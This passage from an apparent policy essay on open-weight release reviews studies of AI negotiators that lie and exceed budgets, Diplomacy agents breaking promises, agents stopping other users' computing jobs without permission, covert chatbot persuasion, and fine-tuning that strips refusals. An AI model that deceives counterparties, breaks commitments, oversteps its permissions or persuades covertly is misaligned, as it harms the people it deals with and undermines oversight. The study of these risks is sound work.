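| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | −6.9% |

Weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers in this test. But a 2% change in price can still be a large part of what a buyer stands to gain. If Tom paid 2% more than £4,500, the extra £90 would be 18% of his £500 surplus.

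Some agents also exceeded their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone agreed to pay $900. Other agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. These models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. The gap in negotiating ability between the best model and the one a poorer customer can afford may last longer than these mistakes do. Among Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

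The advantage of having a stronger negotiator supports arguments both for and against releasing a model's weights. If only large companies can use a strong negotiator, their customers will have to bargain against it with something weaker. Publishing the weights would give customers the same model, though a company could probably still afford more computing power and better instructions.

### AI against trained negotiators

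In *PieArena* (2026), Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 against business students who had just taken a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the role may explain some of its lead.

In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several terms, GPT-5 took a 46.2% share, and the difference from an even split could be chance. This time the two sides swapped roles, and the students had just been coached in trading concessions across issues. GPT-5 also had a program that helped it track the students' preferences and plan each round. The two results don't show whether GPT-5 is worse at complex deals or the students were better prepared for this one.

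A separate test measured how much value two negotiators could create together. Pairs of students reached 87% of the maximum in a job negotiation, pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96%, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents reached 80%. The Claude pairs reached 90% with the planning program. Anyone who downloads a model can add a similar program, so a laboratory should test with one before it calls a model a mediocre negotiator.

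The researchers also had thirteen models negotiate with one another and used a language model to look for lies in the transcripts. The lie rate was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 11.3% for Grok 4, which still got competitive results. Agents often lied more when price was the only issue, perhaps because arguments about price rely on claims that are hard to check, such as a lower quote from someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, was 23.3% in negotiations over several issues and 50.4% in those over price alone.

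Negotiators that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus, about 2 percentage points more for a typical difference in lie rates. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a developer could train a model to lie less without losing much bargaining ability.

### Promises and lies in group games

General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy in full, including the private talks, without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model with published weights. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. The scores combine how long a player survives, how many supply centres it holds and how early it wins.

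The researchers then had GPT-4o identify the promises that four of the models made and check whether the models kept them in their next orders. Kimi-K2 broke 51% of its promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35%, although their game scores were too close to separate. A ranking by score would therefore not show this difference in reliability, which matters a great deal to an ally.

Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. The models often gave orders that the game rejected, and orders to support another player's army were especially error-prone. Promises of support were also among those the models broke most often, between 66% and 76% of the time. Such mistakes should become rarer as models improve, but deliberate betrayal might not. GPT-4o's automatic verdicts are also uncertain, because the researchers checked them mainly by running it again at different settings. CICERO's much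 lower rate of broken commitments is not comparable, because that study counted them as a share of all messages.

Keeping promises may lower a model's score. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players could not communicate. When they could, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. A developer that trained a model only to win could remove that restraint.

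Werewolf tests whether a player can mislead a group. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. The werewolves choose a victim each night, and by day everyone argues and votes to remove a suspect. One villager, the Seer, can learn other players' identities but must convince the group without becoming the next victim. A player's chance of winning depends heavily on its role and team, so the researchers used about 31,000 games to estimate each model's contribution in each role.

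Gemini 3 Pro did best overall at Werewolf, and was good at both deceiving as a werewolf and finding werewolves as a villager. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did poorly as the Seer. But in the same project's poker matches, Gemini 3 Pro lost money and GPT-5.2 won the most, so skill at bluffing with bets doesn't reliably carry over to persuading a group. A release team needs the scores for each role, because a model could get a high overall score either by deceiving well or by detecting deception.

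Wins can also be a crude measure of skill. *Beyond Survival* (2025) instead compared models' choices in Werewolf with those of human players. About half of the scores were below 0.50, and the models were clearly weak at reasoning about deception.

Style is also a poor guide to lying. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. Werewolves used slightly more language expressing certainty than ordinary villagers did, but also more language expressing uncertainty. The researchers didn't check which statements were false, and they warn that these patterns reflect a player's role, not proven lying. Testers can identify lies more reliably by comparing players' claims with the game's record of who was a werewolf.

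### When each person has an agent

Many agents will work for people who mostly want to cooperate but can't all have what they want. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared two setups for such groups, one where each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other, and one where a single agent served everyone. They tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes.

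Groups with separate agents generally did worse than a single agent. With Claude Opus 5, they achieved 30% of the best possible result on the computing budget, compared with 64% for the single agent. As groups grew, fewer of the agents did anything. On group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

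Much of this was poor coordination. The request had been sent to the agent that placed the final order in at least 94% of those orders and bookings, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. More troubling, an agent made at least one change that went against the user's request in 65% to 77% of these runs, depending on the model. Another copy of Claude judged that Claude Opus 5 agents made claims about people without evidence in 58% of runs, but the researchers had not checked its verdicts against human judgements.

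The models differed most in how they treated other users' work. On the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank someone else's job without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had better group results, so a test that measured only group results would have rewarded the interference.

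When the shared ordering software refused to complete an order until the agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73% of retries of previously failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. Because the check is in the shared software, it should also work for agents that run on downloaded weights. Using a single agent for everyone is harder to arrange where interests conflict more sharply, since a landlord and a tenant are unlikely to trust the same one.

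### Measures that matter for release

Winning shows which agent is better at a task, but a laboratory also needs to know who would lose if others used the agent. Four measures give more direct evidence of this.

| Measure | How to test it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus taken from weaker parties | Give the other side a weaker model, less time or worse alternatives, and compare its share with that in an even match | Who pays for the agent's skill |
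| False statements | Compare the agent's claims with the private facts it had | Whether its gains depend on deception |
| Broken commitments | Log promises and later actions, and separate mistakes from deliberate reversals | Whether allies can safely rely on it |
| Collusion | Let competing sellers' agents communicate in some markets but not others, and compare prices | Whether agents cooperate at customers' expense |

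Collusion is secret cooperation between parties who are supposed to compete. None of the experiments above tested for it directly. It is easy to miss because each deal can look normal. A high rate of agreement could be a warning sign if, for example, two landlords' agents are fixing rents. Tenants who join together to resist a rent increase use many of the same skills, so to tell the two apart, testers have to record who is left out of an agreement and what they lose.

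The largest gap is that none of these experiments had an AI system bring several people together in a coalition over something that mattered to them outside a game. GPT-5 bargained with students one at a time, and the MIT competition's 1,550 negotiations with people were also one-to-one. Zhu, Cui and colleagues leave negotiations among several parties to future work, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say it is still unclear how to give individual models fair credit for what a coalition achieves.

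A laboratory could start with groups of three paid volunteers who divide £30 by majority vote over several rounds. In some groups, the AI system would privately advise one member. The researchers would record how often that member ended up in the majority, how much the excluded person took home, and whether members kept their promises in the next round. An hour-long experiment like this would still provide little evidence about a tenants' union or a political faction, where people may spend months deciding whom to trust.

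## Testing what others could make of the released weights

Tests of persuasion and bargaining usually measure a model as its developer built it. Once the weights are public, other people can retrain the model, remove its refusals, and connect it to search engines, messaging accounts or a planning program. A laboratory considering an open release therefore also has to test altered versions, including ones it would never release itself.

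### Why the shipped version misleads

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the danger by counting how many harmful requests a model refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. In their own tests at OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. A private copy that the researchers had retrained scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

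The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards. But one capable team can do it and share the result for everyone else to download. CopyCop's operator probably got his models this way. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger, so refusal scores are most misleading for the strongest models. Safeguards can also disappear by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary customer-service chats may weaken its refusals.

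### Making a small model more persuasive

The best evidence on how much retraining can add to a model's persuasiveness comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the study recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 models on 707 political positions. Conversations averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

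The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. In the simpler one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.3 points to the open models' persuasive effect, which could be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict the effect of a reply given the conversation so far, using 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. In a conversation about bus fares, for example, the reward model might predict that support will reach 61 after a reply full of figures and 57 after an anecdote, so the person gets the figures. This method makes the system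 more persuasive by discarding the persuader's weaker replies, without changing its weights.

With the help of a reward model, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, rose from about 6 points to about 9. This was about the same as the 8.5 points scored in the same experiment by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with about 50 times as much computation as the 8B model, scored 8.1 without a reward model.

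Kobi Hackenburg, one of the lead researchers, told the University of Oxford (2025) that people can fine-tune very small, widely available models to match massive proprietary ones. That claim leaves out the small model's judge, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. The small model can run on a laptop, but OpenAI could have cut off an abusive customer's access to the judge. That obstacle has probably gone, because the best downloadable models are now far more capable than GPT-4o was, and someone could train one of them as the judge. They would still need thousands of conversations with known results, and the researchers have kept theirs private.

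The study also compared the reward model with other ways to increase persuasion.

| Change | Effect without it, in points | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model choosing replies, Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training computation | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

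The figure for computation comes from a line fitted across all the models, on which k times as much computation adds 1.59 × log₁₀(k) points. At that rate, a gain of 3 points would take 10^(3/1.59), or about 77 times as much computation. Among the models post-trained by their developers, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training. A routine update can evidently make a model more persuasive, so testers shouldn't assume that a result for one version holds for the next.

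Despite common worries about targeted messages, personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models each person's opening opinion and reasons, and in some conditions details such as age and party, but no method of personalizing the messages added more than a point. Someone who downloads a model to sway voters can therefore get most of the effect without private data on those voters.

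### Accuracy and lasting effects

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to use facts lowered accuracy more. Under that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Costello and colleagues, however, found that instructing a model to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The results may differ because there is little true evidence for a false theory but plenty for either side of an argument about taxes. A safeguard that kept a model truthful might therefore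 hinder someone promoting a vaccine hoax but do little to hinder a political campaign.

To estimate what someone could achieve by combining everything it tested, *Levers* used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose conditions were predicted to be most persuasive. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Among the people in them who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.1 points. The AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 6 on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

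After a month, the effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 in one set of conversations, and from 9.0 to 3.8 in another. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o had a smaller initial effect of 6.1 points, but 3.0 points remained a month later, so conversation had lost most of its advantage. The researchers ran this follow-up only in their first experiment, before they had built the reward model, so we don't know whether the extra persuasion from a reward model lasts.

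### Later experiments disagree about training

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got nearly the opposite result about training methods. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, and versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model wrote most of the texts. Training on persuasive arguments made the texts more effective than those from an earlier stage of the same model. The effect was fairly small, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals) of 0.30. Further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added almost nothing (d = 0.03).

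The two studies are hard to compare. One tested conversations and the other texts, and the further stage used by Dalmiere and colleagues differs from having a reward model choose among replies. Their experiment may also have been insensitive, because texts from GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral ones, which conflicts with most other research. The two studies do not show that either method always works, and a laboratory that tries only one and finds no gain still knows little about whether the other would work.

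Training may also be getting cheaper. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a persuader against simulated people and rewards it during the conversation for shifting their beliefs. If the trained persuader also works on real people, this method would avoid the cost of tens of thousands of human conversations, which is now probably the largest expense.

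### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-documented worst-case test before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They took that attacker's role and fine-tuned the model using the training methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They call this malicious fine-tuning, and did not release the resulting models.

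Retraining removed nearly all the refusals without reducing the model's general ability. The researchers then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared these copies with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. A model at that threshold could, for instance, meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

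In biology the scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had learned more. Even so, the retrained copy beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point. In cybersecurity the training made little difference. The model mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early, which its original training had already targeted. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field.

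These tests did not cover persuasion. OpenAI says its safety framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement. The researchers left out self-improvement because the model was far from the threshold, but they had no threshold for persuasion to consider. Their results therefore don't show how persuasive a retrained gpt-oss could be. Persuasion might follow the cybersecurity pattern, since a reward model added little to commercial models that had already had extensive post-training, or it might equally follow the biology pattern, since the shipped model nearly always refused to play a con artist.

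METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. The scope was narrow, because OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days and didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published which results would have counted as High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance but didn't share them. In any worst-case test without published thresholds, a laboratory that has already decided to release can find a reason to call almost any score acceptable.

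By November 2026, Tse and colleagues were calling worst-case tests under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before publishing a frontier model's weights. Their framework, which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped write, includes large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation among its red lines, or unacceptable outcomes. The examples of worst-case testing it cites still come from biology and cybersecurity.

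### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Retraining remains a concern for laboratories because most safeguards so far don't survive it. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals, and that methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge often only hide it. Filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs are even easier to avoid, because whoever runs the model can switch them off. They are still useful against accidents and casual misuse.

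Researchers have proposed many stronger defences but have tested them in different ways, which makes their claims hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) addresses the way defences weaken as an attacker continues training. Because of this, a defence can look strong only because the testers stopped training early.

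*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes leaving most of the weights open while protecting a small part that matters for safety, for instance by encrypting it. It assumes that attackers will not delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, because that takes much more work than ordinary fine-tuning. This assumption is reasonable for hobbyists but less reasonable for an intelligence agency, which can pass the altered model to anyone once it has done the work.

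Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data looks more durable, because an attacker cannot recover knowledge that the model never had. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist malicious fine-tuning much better, with no loss on unrelated tasks. But the method has limits even in biology. OpenAI used about half the usual amount of some biological data to train gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict.

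Filtering is even less promising for persuasion. A developer can remove papers about dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. But the most effective instruction in the *Levers* study told models to supply facts and evidence, which people also want from an assistant that explains a pension plan. Thinking Machines Lab is researching whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. Persuasion may be among the hardest to separate, which leaves refusals as the main safeguard. Recipients of the weights can easily remove refusals.

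### What to test and what it would cost

Tse and colleagues describe four groups of recipients, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like the developer's. A laboratory could build a test version for each group.

| Recipients | What they can do to a model | Version to test for persuasion and bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Use published tools and copies that others have altered | Refusals removed, with several sets of instructions |
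| Skilled developers | Fine-tune it on one machine | The same, trained on public examples of successful persuasion |
| Professional teams | Retrain it fully and build agents around it | A reward model, search, memory of past conversations and a planning program |
| Well-resourced organisations | Nearly anything the developer can, with private data | The developer's best training methods and its own records of conversations |

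The laboratory needs to test more than the first row even if it worries mainly about ordinary users, because they can download the versions that other groups make. The bargaining versions need their own training. A test of political persuasion would not have detected the gain that GoodStartLabs got from Diplomacy training. The public model used as the baseline needs the same alterations as the laboratory's model. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival models they used for comparison, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

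OpenAI's assumption that an attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing is a sensible upper limit for a well-funded attacker, but for persuasion, collecting conversations may cost more than the computing. If each conversation cost £5 in pay and fees, collecting as many as *Levers* used for its reward model would cost about £280,000. A government could easily afford that, and a scam centre might pay nothing, since it may already have records of which messages led to payments.

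Measuring the result is cheaper. Suppose the laboratory wants to show that its altered model is no more than m points more or less persuasive than the altered rival. If the two are in fact equal, the number of people it needs for each model, to have an 80% chance of showing this with a 90% confidence interval, is about

n = 17 × (σ / m)²

Here σ is the spread in people's final opinions after allowing for their opening ones. The margins of error in the *Levers* study imply a value of about 15 points. For a limit of 2 points, the laboratory needs roughly 960 people per model, which costs about £10,000 for both models at £5 per person. A limit of 1 point requires four times as many people. A laboratory that can afford to train a frontier model can afford this test, with a follow-up a month later, several times over.

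The testers should show the limit to an outside reviewer before they see any results. They should also try their training method on a model where it ought to work, such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose effect is known to rise by about 3 points with a reward model. If the testers can't reproduce that gain, their failure to improve the new model is probably due more to their method than to the model.

Even a careful negative result shows only what one team managed with its data, methods and deadline. It can support a statement such as "three months of training by our own staff did not make this model more than 2 points more persuasive than the best one already available". That is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate, but it does not set an upper limit on how persuasive others could make the model. Recipients have as long as they like, and they can use training methods and judge models that did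 not exist when the laboratory ran its tests. If a better method appears six months after release, the laboratory can repeat the test, but it can only warn people about the result.

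## Weighing the added harm against the gains of openness

Careful tests can show how much an altered model persuades paid volunteers who have agreed to talk to it. The harm a release adds also depends on how often people have such conversations in ordinary life, and on what persuaders could already do without the new model. The best evidence about ordinary life comes from a field experiment published in November 2026.

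### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which registered voters from three US states used a chatbot service that the researchers had built with most of the features of a commercial one. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions for another eight weeks. In one condition, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. In the other two, the chatbot had no such instructions, but people in one of these groups had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that tried to change their view. The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations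 a week.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviations (the typical spread of opinions) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Rough equivalent on a 0 to 100 scale | 1 point | 12 points |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

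The overt conversation had about the same effect as in earlier experiments, so these voters weren't unusually hard to persuade. But the covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade them, and brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the people assigned to it had not seen the subject mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of that group never saw basic income mentioned.

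Rarity explains only part of the result. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who met the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views didn't change more. The covert arguments were probably too brief to have much effect. Sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one.

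Participants given the slanted chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they used it as much as the others during the experiment.

A determined company could do more than this, because Velez and colleagues gave the model restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. But they chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to shift easily, and they expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue.

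The experiment imitated a company that quietly slants its own popular chatbot. Someone who downloads a model can train it to persuade but, unlike that company, starts with no users.

### Attention and trust

Volunteers in an experiment have already agreed to listen, and they tend to treat the AI as a reliable source. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and argues that real persuaders struggle to get such attention and trust. His main example is the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of that. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

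Some campaigns also used AI systems to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but used such a system to make voters feel that someone was listening. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, but Tadepalli cites a campaign that got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

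The election result is weak evidence because most of that money went to advertisements made with AI rather than conversations with it, and polls can miss by four points for many reasons. With an error that large, an effect of half a point would be too small to detect. The reply rate is more useful because it measures a step that is missing from experiments.

Simon, who also sees attention as the main obstacle, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen's team that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI has made the conversations themselves very cheap, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half because campaigns still have to find people willing to talk.

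The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers worked on several of the largest persuasion experiments, agrees that there is little evidence so far of malicious AI persuasion at scale, but adds that this may change.

One reply to the lack of visible effects is that successful covert persuasion would leave little evidence. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a Zurich team that secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. They ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, whereas an OpenAI test conducted off the forum had put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th. Experiments that forbid such lies may therefore understate what a dishonest operator could do. But people on that forum have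 already chosen to listen, so the case is better evidence about the effect of trust than about whether AI can reach strangers. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, and guesses that current AI persuades somewhat better than an ordinary person and somewhat worse than an ordinary professional.

Fraud can succeed with much less of the public's attention than politics needs. Persuading 50 people out of a million would be a waste of money for a political campaign but may be very profitable for a swindler. The people most likely to believe the swindler also identify themselves by replying. Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, so it offers little reassurance about fraud.

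Distrust of machines may also be a weaker obstacle to persuasion than it seems. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they came from a person. Those who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. But people have little at stake in when they exercise, and they may argue harder about their savings or their vote.

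The attention problem largely disappears if the persuader is an assistant that someone already consults every day. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a more extreme case, in which AI systems also influence a person's allies and nearly all the information that person sees. The field experiment tested only a mild case, with a chatbot that people had known for a month. An assistant that acts for its user may not need to change the user's mind. If someone asks it to find a cheap loan, it can leave out the lenders that don't pay for a mention.

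These replies show that the evidence for small effects comes mostly from politics, and that fraud and trusted assistants could be more dangerous. They are not a reason to believe that a better chatbot could easily swing an election by messaging strangers.

### Marginal risk and its critics

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. The table applies them to a criminal group that runs fake dating chats and might download a more persuasive model.

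| Step | Question | The dating scam |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | An organised group with staff, target lists and money for advertising |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens already? | Such groups defraud people now, with staff and with other models |
| Existing defences | What limits it? | Bank checks, account bans on messaging apps, police |
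| Evidence of marginal risk | What would the new model add? | More money lost per target than with the best model already available |
| Ease of defence | Could society adapt? | Banks could delay large first payments to strangers |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What might make the answer wrong? | The group's real limit may be staff, not skill at persuasion |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The studies of disinformation and targeted phishing both left out existing defences and evidence of marginal risk. They therefore hadn't shown that open models made these problems worse, though their warnings may still be right.

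The framework doesn't always favour release. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, since attackers and defenders both already had tools for that. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and defences were poor. Mass political posting seems closer to the software case, since propaganda was already easy to write. Long private conversations with fraud victims seem closer to the fake images, because until recently a person had to type each one.

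The estimate of a model's added harm can depend on the baseline. At least six companies' safety frameworks refer to the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably judge a rival's abilities or safeguards from outside. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If two chatbots are equally likely to encourage a vulnerable person's delusions, the second still harms people who would never have used the first.

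Small increases can also add up. Suppose the best downloadable model has an effect of 6 points, and laboratories agree to publish only models at most 2 points more persuasive than the best one available. Five releases could then raise the effect to 16 points, an increase of 10, even though each release met the limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces this problem to baselines that include the latest AI models and therefore move with each release. It contrasts them with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and finds that developers often don't make clear which one they use. A laboratory can easily report both. In this example, it would report that the fifth release is 2 points more persuasive than the best model already available and 10 points more persuasive than the original one.

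The blog post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the whole approach. It argues that a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses carelessly can't excuse itself by pointing to another that is just as careless, and that a developer can make any increase in risk look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps. One commenter replied that an extra developer may add little risk if others would probably cause the same disaster anyway. In the commenter's invented example, going from two reckless developers to three raises the chance of catastrophe only from 86.4% to 89.3%. But most harms from persuasion add up, as when one model helps a swindler rob a pensioner and another helps someone rob her neighbour.

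Marginal risk is still the right measure of what a single release changes, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally good one. But it can't show whether the total risk is acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh risks against benefits and doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### A worked estimate

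A rough calculation shows which facts matter most. Suppose someone uses a newly released model to contact a million people about a political question.

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
| Share who have a conversation | 2% | Assumed, guided by the one campaign's 1.7% reply rate |
| Effect of the model they would otherwise use | 6 points | Measured on paid volunteers, assumed for strangers |
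| Effect of the new model | 9 points | Measured on paid volunteers, assumed for strangers |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 40% | Measured after a month for a different model, assumed here |

The two effects are those of a small Llama model without and with a reward model, and the lasting share comes from the follow-up of GPT-4o conversations in the same study. The added effect is

people contacted × share who converse × (new effect − old effect) × share that lasts

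or 1,000,000 × 0.02 × (9 − 6) × 0.4 = 24,000 person-points, where one person-point means one person moved by one point. Spread over everyone contacted, that is 0.024 points each.

None of these inputs is certain, so it helps to change them one at a time.

| Change | Added person-points | Points per person contacted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24,000 | 0.024 |
| Only 0.3% converse, about the share who stayed for an hour | 3,600 | 0.0036 |
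| 30% converse, because they already use the assistant | 360,000 | 0.36 |
| The new model is only 1 point better | 8,000 | 0.008 |
| The persuader had no usable model before | 72,000 | 0.072 |
| Only 15% of the effect lasts, as in the longest follow-up | 9,000 | 0.009 |
| The persuader contacts 50 million people | 1,200,000 | 0.024 |

The share of people who converse affects the result most. Raising it from 0.3% to 30% multiplies the result by 100, while assuming that the release gives a persuader their first usable model, rather than a 1-point improvement, multiplies it by 9. Laboratories can measure the model's advantage fairly precisely, but they know little about who will listen to the people who download it. The 3-point advantage may be too high for a new release, since the best models people can already download are much more capable than the small Llama model.

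The calculation also assumes that the new model doesn't change how many people the persuader contacts. If the model replaces paid staff, the savings could pay for a larger campaign.

We can't tell from a shift in average opinion how many people changed sides. The 24,000 person-points could mean that all 20,000 people who had a conversation moved by 1.2 points, or that 600 of them moved by 40 points and the rest didn't move. The effect on a vote also depends on where people start, because someone who moves from 49 to 51 has changed sides, while someone who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone who had a conversation moved by 1.2 points, about 240 of the 20,000 would cross the midpoint. That could decide a very close local election but would rarely affect a national one.

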